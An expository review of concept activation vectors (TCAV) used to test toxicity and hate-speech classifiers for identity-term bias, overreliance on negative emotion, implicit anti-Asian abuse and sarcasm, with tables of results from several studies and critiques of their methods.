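| Black people | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Disabled people | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

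For gay people, Black people and Muslims, even praise moved most tweets towards the toxic class. The identity attack scores were more extreme, at 0.97 to 0.99 for very positive adjectives about these three groups. The team wrote that "Black people are wonderful" would make a comment more likely to be classified as toxic, an identity attack and an insult. Their scores support the claims about toxicity and identity attack but not the one about insult, because very positive adjectives about Black people scored 0 for insult.

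Sentences about disabled people had the opposite problem. Very negative adjectives scored only 0.41 for toxicity, less than half their score for "These people", and negative adjectives scored 0.01. Every score for identity attack was 0.

Two groups also affected scores for classes that should have been irrelevant. Sentences about gay people scored between 0.73 and 0.88 for "sexually explicit" at every level of sentiment. Neutral sentences about Muslims scored 0.20 for "threat", and negative ones scored about 0.32.

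### Different treatment of sentiment, or different starting points

Nejadgholi and colleagues were interested in procedural fairness, which concerns how a system reaches its decisions and not only how often it gets them wrong. They call a classifier unfair if it ignores or overuses a feature for some groups. The table appears to show this kind of unfairness. As the adjectives become positive, the score for "These people" falls from 0.93 to 0, but the score for Black people hardly falls.

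However, a classifier that used sentiment identically for every group could produce the same pattern. Suppose each slope is the sum of three parts. The sentence form adds −0.3, very negative adjectives add 0.5 and very positive ones add −0.2. The group adds 0 for "These people", 0.6 for Black people and −0.3 for disabled people.

| Subject | Slope, very negative | Slope, very positive | TCAV scores |
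|---|---|---|---|
| These people | 0.2 | −0.5 | 1 and 0 |
| Black people | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1 and 1 |
| Disabled people | −0.1 | −0.8 | 0 and 0 |

Changing the adjective changes the slope by 0.7 in every row. Yet the TCAV scores suggest that sentiment affects the classifier only in sentences about "These people". The score depends only on whether a slope is above zero, so a large enough effect of the group's name hides the effect of the adjective.

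This classifier would still be biased, because a group's name alone would push comments towards or away from the toxic class. The team also concluded that the identity terms outweighed the sentiment. To test whether the classifier treats sentiment differently between groups, one could take the vector for "Black people are ___" filled with very negative adjectives and subtract the vector for the same sentence filled with very positive ones. The parts for the sentence form and the group would cancel, and the remaining slopes could be compared between groups.

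The team suggest adding training comments that praise gay people, Black people and Muslims, and very negative comments about disabled people. This is reasonable advice whichever explanation is right. But it is unclear how urgent it is, because TCAV scores don't measure the size of an effect, and the team reported rises in probability only for "They are ___", not for the groups.

The team chose this classifier partly because Unitary had already tried to make it fair. According to Unitary's *How well can we detoxify comments online?*, one of the fairness measures was how reliably the classifier ranks toxic comments that don't mention a group above harmless comments that do. Suppose that mentioning Black people raises a harmless comment's score from 0.01 to 0.10. If all the toxic comments score above 0.5, the ranking is still perfect, so the measure doesn't reflect the rise, while TCAV counts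 it fully. A classifier can therefore pass a test of its rankings and still have the bias that the team found.

### What other tests found

Tests that use only a classifier's outputs support much of this pattern. Röttger and colleagues gave four detectors plainly harmless sentences such as "I love [group]". Two BERT classifiers got 21.7% and 52.9% of them right, and Perspective, Google's commercial service, got 54.0%. SiftNinja got all of them right, but it also classified every sentence of the type "[group] are disgusting" as harmless.

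Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024), in *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*, used 333 of the HateCheck templates, each filled in with all seven groups. They subtracted the median score of a template's seven versions from the score of each version, then averaged the differences for each group. All five detectors' scores were too high for gay people, Black people and Muslims and too low for women and disabled people. The largest difference was 33.9 percentage points for Black people, in a detector trained specifically to reduce bias. This method gives the size of an effect, which TCAV scores don't, and needs no access to the network's layers.

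More recent systems have less of this problem. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four large language models as hate-speech classifiers in September 2026, using 421 templates in which only the group changed. The models no longer flagged harmless sentences much more often for some groups than for others. The clearest remaining difference was that two models missed hateful sentences about women more often than the same sentences about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. The models often explained these misses by calling the statement personal dislike. Putting a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic into the prompt didn't close the gap.

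Wang and Song looked at yes-or-no decisions, so their results would not show small rises in a score. Also, only 96 of their templates were harmless. Still, the scores for Unitary's classifier describe one network trained on one set of comments, so they are a poor guide to what a moderation system built in 2026 would do.

### One grammatical form

Nejadgholi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one way of expressing sentiment about a group. Other forms, such as "I can't stand ___" or "___ make wonderful neighbours", might give different scores.

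Experiments with rewording suggest that this limit is serious. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) trained a RoBERTa toxicity classifier and took five templates from an existing test of bias. They wrote 43 new versions with nearly the same meaning. For example, "[name] is a [adjective] [identity]" became "[name] can be described as a [adjective] [identity]". Their measure of bias added up how far each identity term's error rate was from the overall rate:

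Σ |FPR − FPRᵢ|

FPR is the overall share of harmless sentences that the classifier wrongly marks as toxic, and FPRᵢ is the share for identity term i. The rewording lowered this measure from 7.69 to 5.78 on average. The corresponding measure for missed toxic sentences rose from 1.22 to 2.77, or by 127%. Seshadri and colleagues did not study concept vectors, but they used the same type of network and similar templates, so rewording probably affects TCAV scores too.

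The 2022 experiment would be more useful if the team repeated every calculation with perhaps twenty sentence forms and reported how much the scores varied. They would also need to vary the name of the group. They tested only "immigrants", though they point out that "immigrants", "migrants" and "expats" have different associations.

TCAV also needs access to a network's layers, which rules out most commercial services. Even with an open model, results can depend on the version. The team tested the downloadable copy of Unitary's *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, which gives different results from Unitary's own software library, according to its download page. The team add that expected scores don't prove a classifier is fair, so the method can't rule out faults beyond those it reveals.

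### Negative emotion as a sufficient sign of abuse

Negative emotion is a useful signal of toxicity, but a classifier can rely on it too much. *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships* (Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2023) describes this error with two terms from logic. A concept is globally sufficient for a label if every text with the concept has the label, and globally necessary if every text with the label has the concept. Negative emotion is neither sufficient nor necessary for abuse. "They are oppressed" contains a negative word but isn't abusive, while a stereotype or an offensive joke may contain no negative words at all. A classifier that treats negative emotion as sufficient will flag texts in which people describe the discrimination they face.

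The team compared three RoBERTa classifiers and named them after their training data. The Civil Comments model was Unitary's classifier from the 2022 experiment. The Jigsaw model was trained on the same news comments plus 160,000 Wikipedia comments, and the TweetEval model was trained on about 12,000 labelled tweets.

The challenge set came from HateCheck and had 140 hateful sentences, such as "[group] are disgusting", and 140 harmless ones, such as "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting". All contain a negative description of a protected group, so a classifier that treats such a description as enough to call a sentence toxic can't tell the two kinds apart.

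A classifier's accuracy depends on the threshold, the score above which a text counts as abusive. The team therefore plotted accuracy against every threshold from 0 to 1 and subtracted the area under the curve from 1. They named the result False_Suff. For a balanced set it has a simple meaning. Accuracy at a given threshold is half the share of hateful sentences above it plus half the share of harmless sentences at or below it. Averaged over all thresholds, the first share equals the mean score of the hateful sentences and the second equals 1 minus the mean score of the harmless ones. This gives

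False_Suff = ½ [1 − (mean score of hateful sentences − mean score of harmless sentences)]

Jigsaw's value was 0.40, so its mean scores for the two kinds of sentence differed by 0.20. Civil Comments had a value of 0.41 and a difference of 0.18. TweetEval's value was 0.50, so its mean scores for the two kinds were the same.

A value of 0.50 doesn't by itself prove overreliance, because a classifier that scored every sentence 0.02 would also get 0.50. The team's plots rule this out, since all three classifiers marked most sentences of both kinds as abusive across a wide range of thresholds. The measure can also understate how well a classifier separates the two kinds. If a classifier gave every hateful sentence 0.6 and every harmless one 0.4, its value would be 0.40, the same as Jigsaw's, even though a threshold of 0.5 would separate them perfectly.

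### Measuring sufficiency without a challenge set

Writing a challenge set takes work, so the team asked whether concept vectors could replace it. They put 368 words for disgust and anger into the template "[group] are ___." and trained linear classifiers to separate these sentences from random tweets. Besides the usual TCAV score, they computed a magnitude:

TCAV_mag = (sum of the positive slopes) / (number of texts)

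The figures in brackets are for random concepts.

| Classifier | False_Suff | TCAV score | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 0.41 | 0.67 (0.5) | 0.05 (0.00) |
| Jigsaw | 0.40 | 1 (0.7) | 0.04 (0.05) |
| TweetEval | 0.50 | 1 (0.7) | 0.15 (0.01) |

TweetEval had both the highest magnitude and the worst result on the challenge set. The TCAV score alone would not have distinguished it from Jigsaw, because both scored 1.

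Nejadgholi and colleagues repeated the comparison with four emotions. For each emotion, they wrote five abusive and five harmless templates and filled them with the names of eight groups, such as doctors, teachers and Canadians. For the concept vectors, they again used the template "They are ___." Each cell lists False_Suff first and the magnitude second.

| Classifier | Disgust | Anger | Sadness | Fear |
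|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 0.13 / 0.05 | 0.35 / 0.02 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.25 / 0.01 |
| Jigsaw | 0.08 / 0.08 | 0.28 / 0.05 | 0.14 / 0.03 | 0.22 / 0.05 |
| TweetEval | 0.36 / 0.20 | 0.36 / 0.17 | 0.35 / 0.11 | 0.35 / 0.13 |

The two measures agree that TweetEval relies on negative emotion the most but on little else, although the team regards their conclusions as similar. With only three classifiers, the measures would agree on the worst one by chance a third of the time even if one measure were useless. Jigsaw did better than Civil Comments on the challenge set for every emotion, yet its magnitudes were higher. Within each of these two classifiers, disgust had both the largest magnitude and the best challenge set result.

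Some of the disagreement may come from the challenge sets. In the HateCheck sentences, "disgusting" occurs in both hateful and harmless examples. In the new set for disgust, an abusive template contains "trash" and a harmless one contains "vindictive", so a classifier could separate them by vocabulary alone. The team say that the magnitude is suitable only for comparing classifiers. That restriction is sensible, but it doesn't explain the reversed order of Jigsaw and Civil Comments.

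The contrast set is another weakness, as in Captum's tutorial, because vectors that separate template sentences from tweets may partly represent the template.

The results for Civil Comments also conflict with those from 2022, when the team used averaged vectors and concluded that this network had learned negative sentiment as a coherent feature. When the team later used linear classifiers and a list of emotion words, the network's TCAV scores ranged from 0.19 for fear to 0.48 for disgust, none of them significant, and the team concluded that it had not fully learned negative emotion as a coherent feature. The two conclusions could both be correct, since the word lists differ, but it is at least as likely that the result depends on how the vector is computed.

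Some researchers doubt that TCAV can measure sufficiency. Yeh and colleagues write that its scores show only whether a concept is related to a prediction. In *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024), Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues connect TCAV with necessity instead. They define necessity as how strongly the concept is present, on average, in texts that the classifier assigns to the class, and prove that the average slope approximates this quantity.

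Their proof applies to a classifier's last layer, where every text has the same slope. It also assumes that a text belongs to the class only if its activation points almost exactly in the direction of the weights. The activations of all texts in the class are then nearly identical to the weights, so their average along the concept vector must be close to the slope. To keep the error below 0.1, the threshold for belonging to the class would have to be at least 0.99875 out of 1. The theorem doesn't refute the method of Nejadgholi and colleagues, because few real classifiers meet this condition and they computed slopes for random tweets instead of texts in the class.

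However, the choice of tweets limits what the method can find. A claim of sufficiency covers every context, including sentences that quote an insult to condemn it. Such sentences are probably rare among random tweets, so the slopes provide little evidence about them. A challenge set tests them directly and also works on commercial services.

Later tests of this kind suggest that the error has become less common. Jin and colleagues tested detectors on harmless texts that GPT-3.5 had written and GPT-4o had labelled for emotion. HateBERT, an older detector, correctly classified as harmless 91% of the texts with positive emotions but only 32% of the 523 with negative ones. For the larger version of Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier that Meta built from a language model, the figures were 98% and 94%. Some newer systems still make the mistake. MiniMax M3.1 Flash, one of the four models in Wang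 and Song's test, flagged 27 of 173 sentences that quoted hate speech to denounce it, even though its explanations mentioned that the hate speech was quoted.

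## Implicit anti-Asian abuse, defined by whole texts

A template needs a list of words to fill its slot, but some kinds of abuse have no such list. The tweet "it is not covid 19 but wuhanvirus" contains no insult, and most of its words also appear in harmless tweets about the pandemic. In April 2022, before the October template experiment, Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko defined concepts like this one by choosing 100 tweets for each (*Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors*). They wanted to know whether classifiers trained before the pandemic would recognise the anti-Asian abuse that came with it, and whether TCAV could explain their failures.

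### Explicit and implicit abuse

The anti-Asian tweets came from two collections. Vidgen, Botelho and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting East Asian Prejudice on Social Media*, labelled 20,000 tweets for hostility towards East Asia. He, Ziems and colleagues (2020), in *Racism is a Virus*, built a collection called COVID-HATE, and Nejadgholi's team used 2,319 of its labelled tweets.

Neither collection separated explicit from implicit abuse, so the team did this themselves. They called a hateful tweet explicit if it contained profanity, insult or rudeness that a reader could recognise as abusive without knowing about the pandemic, and implicit otherwise. In COVID-HATE, 85% of the hateful tweets were explicit, compared with 8% in the part of the East Asian data they checked. They report no measure of how consistently they applied the rule.

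The rule also partly determines the result. A classifier trained before the pandemic should have the most trouble with tweets that require knowledge of it, so a gap between implicit and explicit abuse is expected. The experiment was still worth running, because the classifiers could have failed on explicit abuse too.

Other definitions don't depend on a particular event. *Cracking the Code* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides implicit hate into six ways of encoding a hateful message. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) sorts texts by what a reader needs to know to understand them. Wang, Tao and colleagues consider the meaning of "Black people should just go back to the cotton fields" easy to identify from its wording, even though it contains no profanity. "Look at how 'brave' she is for wearing that" could be praise or mockery, depending on the context.

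Keywords are poor at identifying hate in the pandemic tweets. He et al. trained a small neural network to detect hateful tweets using only counts of the 42 keywords and hashtags they had used to collect the data. It detected 0.2% of the hateful tweets, while a BERT classifier detected 76%. In the East Asian data, even among tweets containing #blamechina, only 60.5% were hostile.

### Six concepts made of tweets

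Nejadgholi and colleagues trained RoBERTa classifiers on different collections and tested them on both sets of pandemic tweets. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen abusive text higher than a randomly chosen non-abusive one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

They then defined six concepts with 100 tweets each:

- random tweets
- tweets containing words such as "covid" and "pandemic"
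- explicit anti-Asian abuse, mostly from COVID-HATE
- implicit abuse from the East Asian data
- implicit abuse from COVID-HATE
- hateful tweets from before the pandemic that weren't about Asian people

For each concept, they computed 1,000 concept vectors, each by averaging the marker token's activations over five randomly chosen examples. They calculated a TCAV score for each vector on 2,000 random tweets and averaged the scores. The random tweets and the tweets about COVID-19 scored 0.00 with every classifier.

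| Training data | AUC, East Asian data | AUC, COVID-HATE | TCAV, explicit | TCAV, implicit (East Asian data) | TCAV, implicit (COVID-HATE) | TCAV, older hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Asian data | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| COVID-HATE | 0.86 | – | – | 0.35 | – | 0.21 |
| Tweets from before the pandemic | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| Wikipedia comments | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.75 |

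The classifier trained on Wikipedia comments had a concept score of 0.96 for explicit abuse and 0.00 for implicit abuse from the East Asian data, and it performed poorly on that data. The classifier trained on the East Asian data had high concept scores for both and an AUC of 0.94. The team concluded that the concept scores explain how well each classifier detects new abuse.

TCAV scores and AUCs match less closely elsewhere in the table. The COVID-HATE classifier had an AUC of 0.86 on the mostly implicit tweets but a TCAV score of only 0.35 for implicit abuse. The Wikipedia classifier had the highest TCAV score for explicit abuse, but its AUC on the mostly explicit tweets was only 0.74. One reason is that a TCAV score for abuse uses only abusive examples, while AUC also depends on the harmless ones. He and colleagues give the example of a tweet that swears while objecting to the name "Chinese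 virus". Mistaking such tweets for abuse would lower a classifier's AUC without changing its TCAV score for explicit abuse.

### How much the scores add to the classifier's own predictions

The 0.32 in the table reflects which five examples went into each vector more than it reflects the 2,000 tweets. Its standard deviation is 0.44, and the largest possible for scores between 0 and 1 with that average is 0.47. About a third of the five-tweet vectors must therefore have scored near 1 and most of the rest near 0. Most of the other scores between 0 and 1 are similarly spread out.

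This is what one would see if the slopes hardly differed from tweet to tweet. The team found that the choice of test tweets made little difference, and they describe the part of the network above the activation as one linear layer. Such a layer computes a raw score of w · a + b from an activation a, so its gradient is w for every tweet. If v is the average activation of five examples, the slope is

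S = w · v = (average raw score of the five examples) − b

The slope is positive whenever the classifier's average raw score for the five examples is above the constant b. The TCAV score therefore nearly repeats the classifier's output on the concept examples, and counting how many of the 100 tweets the classifier flags would give much the same information. This is an approximation, because the standard deviations are slightly too small for an exactly linear layer. Since the Wikipedia classifier misses implicit abuse, its TCAV score of 0.00 for that concept is unsurprising.

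The team do not mark the 0.32 as significantly different from the score for random tweets at p < 0.001. But with 1,000 scores per concept, an ordinary t-test would give a t-value of about 23, far more than that threshold requires. The test must have used fewer observations or worked in some other way, so the lack of significance is weak evidence that the classifier ignores implicit abuse from COVID-HATE.

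### What a zero can mean

Nejadgholi and colleagues give three possible reasons for a TCAV score of zero. The concept may have been absent from the training data, as COVID-19 was from the Wikipedia comments. It may have been present but unimportant for the label, as COVID-19 was in the East Asian data. Or the examples may have too little in common to define a concept, as with random tweets.

A score of zero isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations, but other evidence sometimes is. Incoherent examples probably don't explain the Wikipedia classifier's zero for implicit abuse, because the same 100 tweets scored 0.87 with another classifier. It is more plausible that the training data lacked such abuse. Only 15 words were among both the 100 most frequent in abusive Wikipedia comments and the 100 most frequent in hostile tweets from the East Asian data, and all were ordinary words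 such as "people" and "need". A zero can also be correct, as when the East Asian classifier scored 0.00 for older hate against other groups, which its training labels did not count as hostility towards East Asia.

A TCAV score of 0 can also hide a real effect. If the test tweets resembled the ones the team checked, about 8% of the hostile ones were explicit. Even if the Wikipedia classifier ranked every explicit tweet above every harmless one, it must have ranked implicit tweets above harmless ones about 61% of the time to reach an AUC of 0.64, since 0.08 × 1 + 0.92 × 0.61 ≈ 0.64. So it tended to give implicit abuse somewhat higher scores than harmless tweets. The TCAV score is still 0 because, with plain averages, it depends roughly on whether the examples' average raw score exceeds b, not on whether it exceeds the average for harmless tweets.

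### Dependence on the contrast texts

The team first tried the usual method, training linear classifiers to separate the concept examples from random texts. They found that the choice of random texts affected the results so much that they were "not reproducible", so they used plain averages instead. They mention this in a footnote but give no figures.

Later work on negative emotion by Nejadgholi and colleagues gives some idea of the problem. They went back to linear classifiers, with 50 concept examples and 200 random tweets per vector. When random tweets served as the concept, the TCAV scores had a standard deviation of 0.4. For real concepts, the standard deviation ranged from 0 for the TweetEval classifier to 0.37 for disgust in the Civil Comments classifier.

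This is partly because each activation has 768 numbers, so a flat boundary can almost always separate 250 texts into any two groups. Many boundaries separate them perfectly, and the random texts help determine which one training finds.

Plain averages avoid this problem because they use no contrast set, but they keep everything the concept examples share with other tweets. The difference of averages that Wenkmann and Garreau recommend for stable vectors would have removed this shared part. But it would still have needed suitable contrast tweets, and random tweets are a poor choice here because they differ from the concept examples in topic as well as hostility.

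### What else the tweets have in common

All the hostile tweets are about the pandemic and East Asia. The team's COVID-19 concept controls for the pandemic, and its score of 0.00 suggests that the East Asian classifier doesn't treat every mention of the virus as hostile. But the concept's examples were collected with words for the disease, not for China, so a classifier that reacted to any complaint about China could produce the same results.

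The East Asian data could provide a better control. Vidgen and colleagues labelled 1,433 tweets as non-abusive criticism of an East Asian entity. One of their examples is the claim that the Chinese Communist Party hid information about the virus. The same claim counts as hostility if it begins "It's just like the CCP to". A concept made of 100 critical tweets would share its topic, period and website with the implicit abuse. If it also scored near 0.87, the classifier would have learned to detect negative remarks about China.

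Even human annotators found it hard to tell hostility from criticism. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), averaged 0.53 for hostility and 0.27 for criticism. The two annotators of each tweet disagreed in 22% of cases, which an expert then decided. The concept "implicit abuse" therefore partly reflects the experts' judgment of where criticism ends.

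The Wikipedia classifier scored 0.00 for implicit abuse from one collection and 0.32 for implicit abuse from the other, perhaps because the implicit tweets in COVID-HATE are less implicit. Vidgen and colleagues searched for hashtags about the virus and China or Wuhan. For COVID-HATE, He and colleagues also searched for racial slurs and deliberately chose more tweets with hate terms for labelling. They dropped tweets on which their two annotators disagreed, which probably removed many of the subtlest cases. Vidgen and colleagues kept such tweets, and their experts chose "hostile" somewhat more often than the original annotators had.

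The East Asian classifier scored 0.70 on those tweets, although it was not trained on any from that collection. This is the best evidence in the experiment that the classifier had learned more than the habits of one group of annotators.

### Measuring how explicit a text is

The team also turned TCAV into a measure for single texts, called the degree of explicitness. It starts from the explicit concept, which already scores close to 1. To measure a new text, one draws two explicit examples at random and averages their activations with that of the new text:

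v = (a₁ + a₂ + a_new) / 3

One then computes the TCAV score for v, repeats this with other pairs, and averages the scores. An explicitly abusive text should keep the average near 1, while a text that moves the vector away from explicit abuse should lower it.

The slope along v is the average of the slopes along the three activations. Suppose the slopes for the two explicit examples are 0.5 and 0.3. If the slope for the new text is −0.2, the average is 0.2 and the tweet counts as 1. If it is −1.1, the average is −0.1 and the tweet counts as 0. Repeating this with many pairs gives a graded result.

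On abusive pandemic tweets, this measure separated explicit from implicit examples better than the classifier's confidence did. Confidence is a weak baseline, however, because a classifier can be equally confident that an explicit tweet is abusive and that an implicit one is harmless. The predicted probability of abuse would distinguish these cases, but the team did not report a comparison with it. If the upper part of the network is nearly linear, the slope along the new text's activation is roughly that text's raw score minus b, so the degree of explicitness should rank texts in much the same order as the predicted probability.

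The team's other results fit this explanation. Among texts with a low degree of explicitness, the classifier was usually right about the harmless ones and wrong about the abusive ones. Among texts with a high degree, it was usually wrong about the harmless ones and right about the abusive ones. The measure can't distinguish implicit abuse from ordinary harmless text, because both get low values.

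*ImpScore* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) measures implicitness without an abuse classifier. Its model, trained on 112,580 pairs of implicit and explicit sentences, estimates the gap between a sentence's literal and intended meaning on a scale from 0 to 2. For example, "I'm finding it a bit hard to concentrate" is implicit if the speaker means "You are talking too loudly." On new pairs, the model gave the implicit sentence the higher score about 95% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B, both now old, detected less hate speech as the score rose.

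### Choosing training data

Labelling new tweets is expensive, so Nejadgholi and colleagues used the degree of explicitness to choose which to add to the Wikipedia comments. They ranked the 16,000 training tweets from the East Asian data, added between 1,000 and 6,000 with the lowest values, and retrained the classifier. For comparison, they added the tweets the classifier was least confident about. The last column shows the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, on the original Wikipedia test.

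| Tweets added | AUC, East Asian data | F1, Wikipedia comments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| 3,000 with the lowest degree of explicitness | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 4,000 with the lowest confidence | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| All 16,000 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

The 3,000 tweets did better than the full set that contained them, which suggests that some of the other 13,000 hurt performance. The team attributes this to the collections defining "not abusive" differently. Non-abusive Wikipedia comments are neutral or friendly, while tweets labelled as not hostile to East Asia may still be rude. Choosing texts with low explicitness mostly excludes the rude ones and so avoids contradicting the Wikipedia labels. The method may therefore work partly because of which non-hostile tweets it selects.

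The gap between 0.81 and 0.69 probably overstates the advantage, because the team picked the best number of added tweets for each method using the same test data they report results on. At 5,000 added tweets, the two methods had similar F1 scores on the East Asian data. Adding the tweets chosen for low explicitness made the classifier catch more abuse but also raise slightly more false alarms, which is a reasonable tradeoff if moderators check what it flags.

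### Refining the concept during training

In *KTCR*, Garg, Kavuri and colleagues (2024) went further and used the concept vector to change how a classifier learns. They trained a larger RoBERTa network, the teacher, on hateful and harmless tweets with a low degree of explicitness from the East Asian data. Another network translated the teacher's activations to match those of a smaller RoBERTa network, the student. They then trained a linear classifier on the translated activations to get a concept vector for implicit hate.

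The student learned from labelled texts as usual, but its training objective had an extra term that favoured alignment between the concept vector and a gradient computed from the student's activations. This term is the same whether the two point in the same direction or in opposite directions, so the student still has to learn from the ordinary labels that implicit hate counts as abuse.

The best AUC on the East Asian data was 0.91, compared with 0.81 for Nejadgholi's method. The student model with the best score did worse on Wikipedia comments, with an AUC of 0.93 instead of 0.96. The F1 scores in the paper can't be compared with each other, because Garg and colleagues say they average F1 over both classes, while the earlier figures they copy cover only the abusive class.

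It is unclear how much of the gain came from the concept vector. When the student had seen no East Asian tweets, refinement gave an AUC of about 0.68, little better than the original 0.64. Garg and colleagues also report that using equal numbers of hateful and harmless tweets raised the AUC from 0.81 to 0.91, with refinement in both cases. On a different version of COVID-HATE, the refined classifiers had AUCs between 0.55 and 0.65. These scores can't be compared directly with the earlier 0.78, but they are low for a method meant to help classifiers recognise new forms of abuse.

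## Sarcasm, a concept without a word list

"The weather is amazing" is sincere on a sunny day and sarcastic on a rainy one. A classifier that receives only this sentence has to give it the same score on both days, because the input is identical. Each word's importance score is also the same on both days, whichever method is used to calculate it. The example comes from *(RSA)^2* (2025), a study of how language models interpret figurative language.

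If the text also mentions the weather, the classifier can tell the two cases apart, but word scores still don't show how. Suppose it scores a text +1 if it is sarcastic, −1 if it is sincere, and 0 if either the weather or the remark is missing. As with "not" and "good", a Shapley calculation splits the joint effect equally, so "amazing" gets +0.5 beside "rain" and −0.5 beside "sun". These scores average zero if the two kinds of text are equally common. "Rain" also averages zero if it occurs as often with "terrible" as with "amazing". A list of the words with the highest average scores would therefore leave out two words that the classifier depends on.

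Some phrases have even more readings, such as the Nigerian Pidgin "You don try well well", which can express celebration, pride, sarcasm or contempt according to *Wazobia Eval* (2026), a test of how well models understand the language. In *When Words and Bodies Disagree* (2026), the language model Claude chose gestures and facial expressions to go with lines of dialogue. For three sarcastic lines, it never chose behaviour that contradicted the words when it saw only the line, but always did when it also saw the preceding dialogue. This is the expected result, but three lines are a very small sample.

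### Intended and perceived sarcasm

Most accounts of sarcasm involve an incongruity between what the words literally mean and what the speaker means. *A Survey in Automatic Irony Processing* (Zeng and Li, 2022) describes the classical view that an ironic expression means the opposite of its literal content. On a later view, the speaker echoes someone's thought while tacitly rejecting it, as when a person standing in the rain repeats a friend's promise of "a lovely day". Most linguists treat sarcasm as a kind of irony, often one meant to hurt or ridicule, but most computational researchers use the two words interchangeably.

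Incongruity alone doesn't make a remark sarcastic, because lies and honest mistakes also contradict the facts. Only the speaker's intention distinguishes sarcasm from these, and readers have to guess that intention and often get it wrong.

*iSarcasm* (2019) measured how often readers disagree with a tweet's writer about whether it is sarcastic. It used tweets labeled by the people who wrote them, and three other people judged each tweet in the test set.

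| | Readers: sarcastic | Readers: not sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| Author meant sarcasm | 61 | 26 |
| Author did not | 50 | 322 |

The majority of readers missed 30% of the intended sarcasm, and 45% of the tweets they considered sarcastic were not meant that way. Pairs of readers also disagreed, with kappas between 0.36 and 0.39. The dataset's creators conclude that nobody should trust third-party labels for sarcasm. That is right if the concept is intended sarcasm, but a company that wants to know how customers will read its adverts needs the readers' labels.

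The two kinds of label also seem to depend on different information. *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm* (2019) found that an author's earlier posts helped predict intended sarcasm but not perceived sarcasm. A concept vector trained on readers' labels might therefore represent "sounds sarcastic to strangers", and should be named accordingly.

### Markers used as substitutes

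Sarcasm labels are expensive and disputed, so researchers often look for markers of sarcasm that are easy to find in a text. Each marker also occurs in sincere writing, as these invented examples show.

| Marker | What it captures | Sincere text with the marker |
|---|---|---|
| #sarcasm | The author's wish to flag a joke, or a mention of the topic | "Does anyone still need the #sarcasm tag?" |
| Intensifiers such as "really" | Emphasis | "I really enjoyed meeting your parents." |
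| Interjections such as "oh" | Informal or emotional writing | "Oh, I'm so sorry." |
| A positive word beside a bad event | A contrast in sentiment | "The nurses were wonderful when Dad was dying." |

Hashtags are the most common way to collect examples, but Zeng and Li cite a 2020 analysis by Sykora and colleagues in which trained linguists judged as few as 16% of tweets tagged #sarcasm to be unambiguously sarcastic. One linguistic theory treats "definitely", "really" and "indeed" as signs of an echoed thought. *Irony Detection, Reasoning and Understanding in Zero-shot Learning* (Yi, Xia and Long, 2025) describes one detector that relied on interjections and another that looked for positive sentiment followed by an undesirable situation. This last pattern is the closest to incongruity, but it also matches expressions of gratitude in hard times.

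A concept vector built from such examples can mostly represent the marker. Suppose a text's activation is a common part, plus m if the text contains the hashtag, plus s if it is sarcastic. If 16% of the tagged tweets and 2% of the untagged ones are sarcastic, the difference of averages is

v = m + (0.16 − 0.02) s = m + 0.14 s

The hashtag then has about seven times the weight of sarcasm, and a high TCAV score could mean only that the classifier responds to hashtags. This worry is realistic, since *Commander-GPT* (2025) found in its error analysis that one method of prompting language models was biased towards treating hashtags as signs of sarcasm. Deleting the hashtags before computing the vector removes m, but tagged tweets may still differ from untagged ones in topic, tone and authorship.

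Classifiers trained on one collection often fail on another, which suggests that they have learned some of these differences. When Yi and colleagues trained and tested BERT on the same dataset, it scored 0.69 on a later version of iSarcasm and 0.78 on SemEval, which contains tweets found through irony hashtags and then labelled by hand. When they trained it on one and tested it on the other, the scores fell to 0.45 and 0.51. Transfer was much better, between 0.64 and 0.79, among three datasets that cover different forms of irony (general sarcasm, rhetorical questions and exaggeration) but come from the same website and share a group of annotators.

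### A matched-pair design

To separate sarcasm from its markers, one can keep the wording of a remark fixed and change only the situation. The following design is a proposal, not a published experiment. It starts with two situations and two remarks:

| Situation | "The weather is amazing." | "The weather is terrible." |
|---|---|---|
| It has rained all week. | sarcastic | sincere |
| The sun has shone all week. | sincere | sarcastic |

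If a(x, y) is the activation for situation x followed by remark y, the concept vector is

v = ½ [a(rain, amazing) − a(sun, amazing) + a(sun, terrible) − a(rain, terrible)]

Each situation and each remark occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so anything that "rain" or "amazing" adds to the activation regardless of what it is paired with cancels. Only the effect of the combination remains. With just the first two terms, the vector would also represent bad weather.

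This vector could still represent incongruity in general, so the researcher needs a second comparison. "Our picnic is today. It has rained all week. The weather is amazing" is sarcastic. If the first sentence is "Our crops were dying", the other two sentences are sincere. A vector that only detects praise beside bad weather would treat both texts alike. The researcher would need examples from many such situations, because a vector based only on this one might represent picnics instead of sarcasm.

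Next, the researcher adds "oh", "really" and a hashtag to equal shares of the sarcastic and sincere texts. The researcher then tests the vector on texts about new situations, in which the sincere texts contain these markers and the sarcastic ones don't.

| Test text | If the vector represents sarcasm | If it represents the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic, without the marker | High similarity | Low similarity |
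| Sincere, with the marker | Low similarity | High similarity |

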